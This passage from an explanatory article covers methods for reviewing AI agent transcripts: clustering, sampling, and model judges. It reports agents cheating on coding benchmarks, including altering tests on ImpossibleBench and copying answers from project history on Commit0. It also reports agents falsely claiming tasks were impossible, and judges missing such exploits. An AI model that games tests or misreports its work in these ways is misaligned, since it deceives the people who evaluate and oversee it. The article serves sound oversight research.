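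In all three collections the misbehaving steps were similar enough to form dense areas, but on ImpossibleBench they made up only 1.1% of all steps. Most of the dense areas there must have contained ordinary work such as reading files and running tests. GPT-5 did the same work on the original tasks, so subtracting the map of those tasks from the map of the impossible ones removed much of it and left mainly what GPT-5 did differently when the task was impossible.

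Without the comparison, the standard deviation of the ImpossibleBench rank was 72, larger than the average. The reviewer would have reached an altered test early in some repetitions, and only after far more than 62 readings in others. With the comparison, the standard deviation was 1. A reviewer gets only one attempt at a collection, so this reliability matters almost as much as the better average.

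Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that Hodoscope needs at least two groups to compare, and that its advantage shrinks when a misbehaviour is equally common in all of them. If all 15 models on Commit0 had looked through the project's history equally often, the difference on that part of the map would have been close to zero. The reviewer would then have had to rely on density within a single group, which is enough on Commit0 but probably would not be for a rarer behaviour.

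A difference between groups isn't necessarily a fault either. One model may debug differently from another. Hodoscope marks a difference in red whether or not it's a fault, so the reviewer has to read some of the steps to find out.

Zhong and colleagues also warn that a misbehaviour in very few runs, or only one, may not form a visible cluster. Their method looks for concentrations, so it is little help with an error that happens once, as in the invented run that gave Trudy administrator rights.

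### What the summaries remove

Embedding the original text of each step instead of a summary raised the average rank on iQuest/SWE-bench from 3 to 31, slightly worse than random. This is probably because each step contains file paths, function names and pieces of code from a particular project, which can dominate the embedding. Steps in which agents search for a function then end up far apart if the projects differ, and a step that involves cheating ends up close to ordinary steps from the same project.

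The summarising model therefore has instructions to leave out the names of projects, files and functions. For example, it should describe a search for "def resolve" as searching the codebase for a function definition. It must also note when a step failed, so that a failed attempt to move a file and a successful move have different descriptions. Zhong and colleagues adjusted these instructions using 19 ordinary steps, none of which involved cheating. They wanted steps with the same purpose to have similar embeddings, whatever the project.

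Summaries can hide the detail that a verdict depends on, as in the earlier example of an agent that "fixed the failing test". This matters less here than in label propagation, because the summary only determines where a step appears on the map, and the reviewer opens the original step before judging it. But if a summary described an altered test as an ordinary edit, the step could still appear among thousands of harmless edits, where the reviewer would be unlikely to look.

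The summarising model only has to describe similar steps in similar words, not recognise cheating, which may explain why cheaper models did nearly as well. With GPT-4o-mini as the summariser and an older embedding model, the average ranks were between 2 and 4. Both models date from 2024, before the Commit0 test existed. Summaries account for most of the method's cost, since a model has to read every step. The total was about $35 for the 11,855 steps in one run on iQuest/SWE-bench with the standard models.

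### A loophole in Commit0

When Zhong and colleagues first examined the Commit0 runs, nobody had reported a problem with the test. They noticed a group of steps on the map that was far more common for MiniMax-M2.5 than for the other models. In these steps, the agent looked through the project's history, found the version from before the code was removed, and copied it. Zhong and colleagues discovered this after less than ten minutes of reading.

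The runs came from OpenHands, a developer of coding agents that also publishes a ranking of models. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, describes the repair, which was to give agents a copy of the project without its earlier history. OpenHands then ran the test again:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Running time before | Running time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
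| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

Every score is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks. MiniMax-M2.5 would then have fallen from eight solved tasks to three, and each of the other four models would have lost two. That large drop, together with a running time nearly four times as long, is strong evidence that MiniMax-M2.5 had been copying. The evidence is weaker for the other four, since an agent's score may vary by two tasks between runs. Neubig says only that their lower scores suggest some use of the history.

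This discovery illustrates what a cluster can add to reading single items. Looking at a project's history is normal in programming, but on Commit0 it was cheating because the history contained the answers. Once a reviewer knows that, one verdict might be right for nearly all such steps on this test. Copying that verdict to similar steps on another test, where the history held no answers, would wrongly label agents as cheating for normal behaviour. The condition that nothing outside the text should affect the verdict therefore holds within Commit0 but not across tests.

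Zhong and colleagues also tried using what reviewers find to improve automatic judges. They picked six examples of cheating from the ImpossibleBench map, again in under ten minutes, and added them with comments to the instructions of four language models. Each model then read complete runs and scored how suspicious they were. The researchers measured the probability that a model scores a random cheating run above a random honest one:

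| Judge | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, with extended reasoning | 0.967 | 0.926 |

The examples helped the weaker judges but harmed the strongest. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, GPT-5.4-mini caught 86% of cheating runs without the examples and 58% with them. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have made it focus on those particular tricks. The judge reads each run separately, so this approach avoids copying verdicts from one run to another. But a reviewer who has found one kind of failure can't assume that describing it to a judge will help the judge find failures in general.

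### One test run per cluster

In software testing, a program may have thousands of test inputs, and someone has to check whether each output is correct. Dickinson, Leon and Podgurski (2001), in *Finding failures by cluster analysis of execution profiles*, compared ways of using clusters to decide which outputs to check and found that sampling from clusters was more effective than simple random sampling.

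Leon, Masri and Podgurski (2005), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Test Case Filtering Techniques*, continued this work on three programs written in Java. They knew which tests failed and had sorted the failures by the underlying defect:

| Program | Tests | Failures | Distinct defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| javac, which compiles Java programs | 3,140 | 223 (7.1%) | 67 |
| Xerces, which reads XML files | 1,663 | 10 (0.6%) | 5 |
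| JTidy, which checks web pages | 500 | 24 (4.8%) | 6 |

The items in this experiment are runs of a program, and their features are counts of events during each run, such as how often each part of the code ran. Leon and colleagues call each run's counts its profile. They grouped runs with similar profiles, drew one run at random from each cluster, and recorded how many defects the chosen runs revealed. They varied the number of clusters from 1% to 30% of the number of tests and repeated each draw 1,000 times.

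Checking one test run per cluster revealed defects more efficiently than random sampling. It had no clear advantage over a method without clusters, which repeatedly picks the test that runs the most code not covered by earlier picks. On Xerces, that method covered every basic block (a stretch of code without branches) with 9.8% of the tests and found 40% of the defects. If each of the five defects had caused two of the ten failures, a random sample of the same size would find about 19% of the defects on average.

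The advantage over random sampling contrasts with the poor results for evenly spread readings in the Hodoscope experiment, probably because the failures were in different places. Leon and colleagues explain that unusual runs tend to end up in isolated clusters, and that failed tests often form small clusters. Taking one reading per cluster favours small clusters, as the earlier formula comparing it with random sampling shows. In the Hodoscope experiment, the cheating agents repeated the same few tricks many times, so their steps formed dense areas, and an unusual step was often harmless.

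The clusters were also small. When the number of clusters is 5% of the number of tests, each cluster contains 20 runs on average, and at 30% it contains about three. The earlier example had 200 outputs per cluster, so the software results are most relevant to a reviewer who can read many more outputs than that example required.

Leon and colleagues found that simple profiles, which counted how often each function ran, worked about as well for clustering as detailed ones, which recorded how information moved between variables. The detailed profiles were far larger. For just the first 700 javac tests, the records of how every pair of program statements was connected took up about a gigabyte. Using more detailed profiles did not necessarily reveal more defects, at least with this way of choosing runs.

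They also tested failure pursuit, which starts by checking one run per cluster. If a run failed, the tester checks its five nearest neighbours, then the neighbours of any further failures, until no new ones appear. Failure pursuit uses similarity to a failed run only to choose which runs to check next, whereas label propagation would assume that the similar runs had failed too.

None of these results measures the accuracy of copied verdicts. A developer needs only one failure per defect, because repairing the defect should fix the other failures it causes. On javac, 67 well-chosen runs could reveal every defect behind the 223 failures. Someone who needs a correct verdict on each run would still have to identify the other 156 failures.

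### Different faults in one group

A developer who reads one failure per group will miss a fault if all its failures are grouped with failures from another cause. This can happen in fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see which ones make it crash. A handful of faults can produce thousands of crashes, so developers group the crashes and examine one from each group. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) measured how often they miss faults this way.

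A common way to group them uses the stack trace, the list of functions that were active when the program crashed. Suppose a faulty function called `format` damages a piece of text and passes it to `prepare`, which passes it to `output`, where the program crashes. The trace lists `output`, `prepare` and `format`, followed by whichever function called `format`. The developer has to decide how many of these names to compare:

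- With two names, a crash from any other faulty function that passes damaged text to `prepare` joins the same group.
- With three names, all crashes caused by `format` share a group, and that other function gets its own.
- With five names, crashes from the same fault split into different groups if different functions called `format`.

Three names happen to be right in this example, and the researchers used three in their experiment. No number is right for every fault.

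To find out which crashes had the same cause, they used the later history of a program called cxxfilt. They built 812 versions of it and ran 57,142 crashing inputs on each. If an input stopped crashing in a particular version, they attributed the crash to the fault repaired there. They checked the repairs by hand, and split one large update into five separate repairs. This gave nine distinct faults:

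| Fault | Crashing inputs | Groups containing it | Groups that also contain other faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 232 | 15 | 14 |
| A | 228 | 9 | 7 |
| C | 106 | 24 | 3 |
| I | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

There were 595 groups for nine faults, or 66 times as many groups as faults. Reading one crash per group would still reduce the number of readings by 99%. The extra groups add reading time but don't cause reviewers to miss faults. Reviewers can miss a fault when they read only one crash from a group that contains more than one fault, as roughly 16% of the groups did.

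Faults G and I are both rare, but a reviewer is much more likely to find fault I. Its ten crashes fill four groups that contain no other faults, so a reviewer who reads one crash per group is certain to find it. The two crashes from fault G are in separate groups, each mixed with crashes from other faults. If each of those groups had 100 members, for example, a reviewer who read one random member of each would find fault G only about 2% of the time. Deduplication that kept one crash per group could easily discard both crashes, which are the only evidence that fault G exists.

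The fuzzers had already used a different method to remove duplicates, comparing which parts of the program each input ran. That method treated almost every crash as unique and left about 57,000 inputs for nine faults, so it saved hardly any reading. Comparing three function names saves nearly all of that reading but sometimes puts different faults in the same cluster.

The results come from one small program. Some inputs still crashed the latest version, and the researchers could not explain why four others had stopped crashing. All the items are known failures, so the experiment measures whether groups separate one fault from another, not whether they separate good outputs from bad.

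Developers also have a safeguard that reviewers of text lack. After fixing the fault behind one crash, they can rerun every other input in its group. Any input that still crashes probably has a different cause, so this would reveal fault G without anyone reading the whole group. A reviewer who rejects one harmful chatbot reply has no equivalent test for the other replies in the cluster, and can learn whether they are harmful only by having each one judged.

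## How to check a cluster with more than one judgement

Copying a verdict to a whole cluster is justified only if it is also right for the members the reviewer hasn't read. Reading one member can't test this, because there is no other verdict to compare it with. If the reviewer reads a second member and reaches a different verdict, copying either one to the whole cluster would be wrong for some members. Reading every member would settle the question, but then clustering would save no work.

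Several methods lie between these extremes, and each finds different errors. We can compare most of them on the earlier example of 10,000 outputs in 50 clusters of 200, with 20 serious errors.

### Several random readings per cluster

The simplest change is to read several random members of each cluster instead of one. If the 20 errors are in 20 different clusters and the reviewer reads k members of each, the chance of seeing at least one error is 1 − (1 − k/200)²⁰.

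| Readings per cluster | Total readings | Chance of seeing at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 9.5% |
| 3 | 150 | 26% |
| 5 | 250 | 40% |
| 10 | 500 | 64% |
| 28 | 1,400 | 95% |

With ten readings per cluster, the chance of finding at least one error is 66% if all 20 errors are in one cluster. Drawing 500 outputs from the whole collection gives a 64% chance wherever the errors are. Dividing the readings among clusters therefore barely helps to find rare errors, but it does ensure that reviewers read some outputs from every cluster.

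Repeated readings are more useful against ordinary mistakes. Suppose 160 members of a cluster should get one verdict and 40 should get the other. One random reading gives the minority verdict 20% of the time, and copying it would mislabel 160 outputs. If the reviewer reads nine members and copies the more common verdict, the risk of copying the minority verdict falls to 2%, and the expected number of wrong verdicts falls from 64 to about 42. That number can't fall much further, because copying the majority verdict still mislabels the other 40 members.

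A cluster can also contain errors that a reviewer's sample misses. If a reviewer reads ten items from a cluster and finds no errors, the cluster's error rate could still be as high as 26%, according to the exact version of the rule of three.

If one of the ten readings is an error, the reviewer could stop copying verdicts in that cluster and read the other 190 members. This would find all the remaining errors if they were in the same cluster, but none if they were scattered across other clusters.

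The review time depends on the type of item. The teacher with the flat list took 10 seconds per answer, and at that speed 500 quiz answers take 83 minutes. Reviewing 500 agent sessions at five minutes each takes about 42 hours.

### The centre, the edge and a random member

A reviewer who can read only three members of each cluster might choose the medoid, the member farthest from it, and one random member. In the twelve-answer example, the farthest member of the speaker cluster is "speaker of the senate", so this method finds the mistake that a single reading missed.

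Horbach and Palmer (2016), in *Investigating Active Learning for Short-Answer Scoring*, compared ways of choosing which student answers a person should score to train a classifier. They describe why central and distant items complement each other. Choosing the most typical answers never selects outliers, while choosing answers unlike those already scored tends to select them. For training the classifier, choosing answers it was currently unsure about worked better than either method, especially when some scores were much more common than others, but the results varied widely between questions.

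The farthest member is a good choice only if errors lie at the edge. In the earlier cluster, with 180 identical good outputs and 20 identical errors at a distance of 0.04, the medoid is good and the farthest member is an error, so the reviewer is certain to see one. If a harmless oddity at a distance of 0.3 replaces one good output, it becomes the farthest member. Only the random reading can then find an error, with a chance of 20/198, or 10%. Three random readings instead would find one 27% of the time.

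This method requires 150 readings for 50 clusters. Only the 50 random readings can be used to estimate the error rate, because the other 100 are chosen by distance.

### Splitting a cluster when verdicts disagree

When two judgements from the same cluster differ, the reviewer can split the cluster and judge the parts separately. Powergrading also splits clusters into subclusters, but the computer does this before anyone has judged an answer. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, use the judgements to decide where to split.

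Their method starts with a tree of clusters. One cluster at the top contains everything, and each branch divides a cluster in two until every item is alone. The review then repeats these steps:

1. A person judges a few random items from the current clusters.
2. The computer counts each verdict in every cluster of the tree that contains the item.
3. It calculates how common each verdict is in a cluster, with a margin of error.
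4. It replaces a cluster with smaller ones if this lowers the estimated share of wrong verdicts and enough readings support the new verdicts.

When the budget runs out, the computer copies each cluster's most common verdict to its unread members. The margin of error is approximately

Δ = 1/n + √(p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of readings from the cluster and p is the share of them with the verdict in question. With two possible verdicts and the setting that Dasgupta and Hsu used, a cluster may take a verdict if p − Δ is above 1/3.

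Suppose that a reviewer has read 20 of a cluster's 200 members and found four bad ones. The tree divides the cluster into parts of 150 and 50:

| | Readings | Bad | Most common verdict | p | Δ | p − Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cluster of 200 | 20 | 4 | good | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Part with 150 members | 15 | 0 | good | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Part with 50 members | 5 | 4 | bad | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

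Marking the whole cluster good would give an estimated 20% of its members the wrong verdict. Splitting it reduces the estimate to 0.75 × 0% + 0.25 × 20% = 5%. Both parts pass the 1/3 threshold, so the computer splits the cluster.

The threshold stops the computer from acting on too few readings, which is a drawback when errors are rare. If the reviewer had read only one member of the smaller part and found it bad, Δ would be 1 and p − Δ would be 0, so the computer would not accept "bad" as the verdict for that part. The part would keep the whole cluster's verdict of "good". A reviewer looking for serious errors should therefore treat a single bad reading as a reason to read more, whatever the threshold.

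Even this caution is no guarantee for a small sample. Dasgupta and Hsu use a wider margin to prove their results. For ten readings, that margin is greater than 1, so it rules out nothing. They note that calculating the interval directly from the binomial or hypergeometric distribution is more accurate.

The method also directs new readings towards clusters that are large or seem mixed. Dasgupta and Hsu describe a case where this does worse than random sampling. Two clusters are equally large, but one has 5% minority verdicts and the other 50%, so the second gets ten times as many readings. However, no split can improve the second, while a split could make the first completely pure. They also warn against ignoring clusters that look pure, since only further readings can show that they are mixed.

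In one test, Dasgupta and Hsu looked for at least one example of each of seven classes among 43,500 items. The rarest class made up 0.014% of the items, or about six. Their method needed 880 readings, while random sampling needed more than 8,000. This is the best evidence here that clusters can help a reviewer find something rare. But the method only helps if the clusters at least partly match the classes, and dangerous instructions that differ from safe ones by a single word may not end up in a separate cluster.

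A second test shows how many errors the method makes when the aim is to label everything. With 400 labels for 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the method divided the images into about 50 clusters. Copying each cluster's majority label to all its images gave wrong labels for about 12% of them, or about 1,200 images. Clusters of newsgroup posts were poor when based on raw word counts, but improved with other ways of representing the text.

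Herbst and Huang (2019), in *Bounded Expectation of Label Assignment*, object that a tree built without verdicts often doesn't match the verdicts, however many items people go on to read. Their method trains a model on the verdicts so far and uses it to split clusters. These splits can rest on chance, because if a reader judges one of ten items bad, a program can nearly always find some word or length that sets it apart. Herbst and Huang therefore use about half of the verdicts to choose each split and the other half to test it.

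With either method, reviewers have no reason to split a cluster when every reading agrees, but the cluster may still contain an error. If a cluster has 199 good members and one error, three members chosen at random will all be good 98.5% of the time.

### Reading every item that fits nowhere

Some items have a cluster to themselves or belong to a leftover group like Powergrading's misfit cluster. These items have no close neighbours, so one judgement can't cover several of them and the reviewer should judge each one. If there are 200 such items among 10,000, the reviewer reads all 200 and catches every error they recognise.

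It would have found the invented run in which an agent gave Trudy administrator rights, because that run was in a cluster of its own. It would not have found "speaker of the senate", which was in a cluster with correct answers. It would also miss an unusual error that occurred three times and formed its own cluster, unless the reviewer read all clusters below a certain size.

Checking can take much more work when the grouping is strict. In OverCode's powers exercise, 684 of the 3,842 solutions were in groups of their own, so reading them all would take 18% of the work of reading everything. Many such items may be harmless. When Prasad and colleagues labelled wrong examples that matched none of their faulty programs, more than 80% were typing errors or had nothing to do with a misunderstanding.

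### A random audit that ignores the clusters

For an audit, the reviewer draws items at random from the whole collection, ignoring clusters. Every item is equally likely to be chosen, so the share of bad items in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in the collection, with no weighting.

The other methods don't have this property. In the earlier example, half of a cluster of 5,100 was bad and the 49 small clusters were clean. Ten random readings per cluster would give an average estimate of 1% bad, although the true share is 25.5%. Weighting each cluster's result by its size would correct this, a step that a random audit doesn't need.

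An audit can also measure how often label propagation gives items the wrong verdict. The reviewer judges each sampled item, then compares that verdict with the one the computer copied to it. If six of 200 differ, an estimated 3% of the copied verdicts are wrong, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 6%. In a collection of 10,000, that is about 100 to 640 wrong verdicts. The comparison is fair only if the reviewer can't see the copied verdict while judging. Dubois and colleagues recommend the same precaution for people who check automatic tools.

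Herbst and Huang note that random sampling adds no bias but struggles to find rare classes. A random audit of 200 outputs has a 33% chance of including at least one of the 20 serious errors. It also gives little information about any one cluster, since it includes an average of only four outputs from each cluster of 200.

### When a model reads every item

All these methods leave most outputs unread. Language models can now read every output, with clusters used only to organise the findings. Each item is then judged directly, so no verdict has to be copied across a cluster.

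Docent, a tool from the AI research organisation Transluce, can review transcripts individually before grouping the findings. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, one model reads 100 transcripts separately and summarises any mistakes the agent made. A second model then reads all the summaries together and sorts them into five to ten categories. If the categories are poor, the reviewer gets a confusing overview, but the findings about individual transcripts don't change.

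The reading itself can be difficult because a single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, the pieces of words that models process, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*. Transluce also warns that a model asked to compare two transcripts may report a difference that doesn't exist. It recommends having the model measure something in each transcript separately, such as how long the agent spent exploring files, and then comparing the results.

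Meridian Labs built *Inspect Scout* with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its "scanners" automatically search transcripts for text patterns or have a model answer a question about them. Dubois and colleagues used it to look for refusals in the computer-security transcripts. A keyword scanner for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few, but the researchers then found clear refusals that contained none of the expected words.

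They replaced it with a model that read whole transcripts and sorted them into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. On 400 transcripts that a researcher had labelled, it reached an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting whether the agent had refused. F1 is high only if a scanner finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. The review also showed that some agents gave up, claiming that the task was impossible, and Dubois and colleagues had to widen their definition of an indirect refusal to include this. A scanner can match the labels closely even when the definition behind both is incomplete.

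The US standards agency NIST (2025) had three models read each transcript for signs of cheating. The instructions listed known types of cheating and an "other" category. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10 and cited the relevant messages by number, so that a person could check them quickly. NIST found it useful to start with "overzealous" reviewers and remove false alarms later, because a cautious reviewer might miss a whole type of behaviour. People confirmed every case of successful cheating that NIST reported, but NIST acknowledges that the models may have missed others.

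### Testing a pattern on every trace

*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Scale AI that combines a small sample with a complete search. AI agents called scouts read some of the traces and propose patterns. Other agents, called investigators, each test one pattern against every trace and report how common it is, with references to the traces. In one case, 94 of 112 wrong answers that involved Python came from code that ran without an error message but used the wrong mathematical model.

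On two collections of traces, a run cost an average of $44 and took 48 minutes. On a third, with much longer traces, it cost about $174.

In one study, 12 software engineers used reports to improve an agent that worked on spreadsheets. The original agent solved 27.0% of the test tasks. This rose to an average of 57.4% with reports from Insights Generator and 43.2% with reports from a simpler system. On a harder set of tasks, the two differed by only about two percentage points, which could have been chance.

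Another experiment shows the value of reading each trace. An agent that originally solved about 31 of 144 tasks solved 34 after a coding agent used the reports to repair it. When Manglik and colleagues removed the function that has a model extract information from each trace, the number fell to 19. Both results for the repaired agent come from single trials, but removing any other component reduced the number solved by at most four.

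These studies measure whether reports help developers improve an agent, which depends mostly on common faults. The investigators begin their complete search only after the scouts have read a sample, so they can look for a rare error only if it, or something like it, appears in that sample. If scouts read 50 random traces from a collection of 10,000 with 20 serious errors, they have a 9.5% chance of seeing at least one, the same as a person would.

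### What model judges miss

Having a model read every item helps only if the model recognises the error. Zhong and colleagues showed a model judge the `git log` exploit, and the judge passed it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) covers a larger set of misses, made by an automatic check on an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one set of 100 test conversations, people found 23 defects, but the check flagged none of the conversations. In another set, it caught two of nine recurring problems.

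Many of the defects depended on several messages. For example, one customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. To judge the agent's response, the reviewer has to remember which products contain dairy.

The model flagged more suspected faults than these results suggest. It wrote notes about them in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order, but the model's scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalization. It marked 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The final check didn't use those scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. Much of the problem therefore came from the system's design, and a better model would not have fixed that part.

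Missing context can be just as damaging. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), model judges without the source document reached a balanced accuracy of at most 0.587, where guessing would score 0.5. With the document, every judge reached at least 0.775. Similarly, a judge that sees only "Done, I deleted the reports folder" can't tell whether the user asked for the deletion.

If a judge's error rates are known, a standard formula can correct the share of items that it flags:

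true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of bad items that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good items that it passes. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of 1 flags 10% of items, the true share of bad items is 0.10/0.20, or 50%. If specificity is 0.95, the true share is 0.05/0.15, or 33%. But if the judge flags nothing, the formula can't give a positive result. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the absence of flags gives no information about the true rate without independent data from people.

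The reviewer therefore has to read some of the items that the model passed, as Dubois and colleagues also advise, though they leave open how many. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 outputs contain serious errors, and the model flags 100 outputs, of which a person confirms 15 as serious errors. The other five are among the 9,900 unflagged outputs. A random sample of 300 of those has a 14% chance of including at least one, and a sample with no errors is still consistent with an error rate of 1%, or about 99 errors.

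Human reviewers miss errors too. Two people independently read 80 of the coffee agent's conversations. One reported defects in 15 and the other in nine, and both reported defects in eight of the same conversations. In seven of the eight conversations where they disagreed, one of them had missed a real defect.

### Dividing 500 judgements

Suppose that a reviewer can read 500 of the 10,000 outputs. The algorithm has put 9,800 of them into 50 clusters of 196, and the other 200 fit nowhere. That is 2% of the total, at the low end of the Powergrading projection. One possible plan has three parts:

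| Part | Readings | If every reading is clean | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three random outputs from each cluster | 150 | An individual cluster could still be up to 63% bad | Whether a cluster has a bad minority |
| Every output that fits nowhere | 200 | None of the 200 has an error that the reviewer recognises | Anything about the other 9,800 |
| Random audit of all 10,000 | 150 | At most about 2% of all outputs are bad | Whether there are 20 serious errors or none |

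The 63% and 2% are 95% limits. The clusters are the same size, so the reviewer can combine the clean readings from the first and last rows, which lowers the limit for the whole collection to about 1%, or 100 outputs.

The cluster readings are mainly useful for finding clusters too mixed for one verdict to be copied to every item. If 30% of a cluster should get a different verdict from the rest, the verdicts from three readings will differ 63% of the time, compared with 27% if the share is 10%. When they differ, the reviewer needs more readings to split the cluster, and this plan leaves none.

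The audit may select a few outputs that the reviewer has already read for another part of the review. The reviewer should keep these outputs and their verdicts in the audit, because the sample would no longer be random if unread outputs replaced them. If the copied verdict is wrong for three of the 150 audited outputs, the estimated share of wrong verdicts is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 5.7%.

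Whether this plan finds serious errors more often than a random sample of 500 depends on where they are:

| Where the 20 errors are | Chance of seeing one with this plan | With 500 random outputs |
|---|---|---|
| One in each of 20 clusters | 46% | 64% |
| All in one cluster | 47% | 64% |
| At least one among the 200 that fit nowhere | 100% | 64% |

The three-part plan is better than the random sample if there is more than about a 34% chance that at least one error is among the 200. If errors were no more likely than other outputs to fit no cluster, that chance would be 33%, and the two plans would be about equally good. Reading the 200 is therefore worthwhile if errors tend to be unusual, as many of the failed program runs were in the experiments by Leon and colleagues. The random sample is better if errors closely resemble good outputs. With 20 errors scattered among the ordinary clusters,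 the three-part plan would find none of them 54% of the time.
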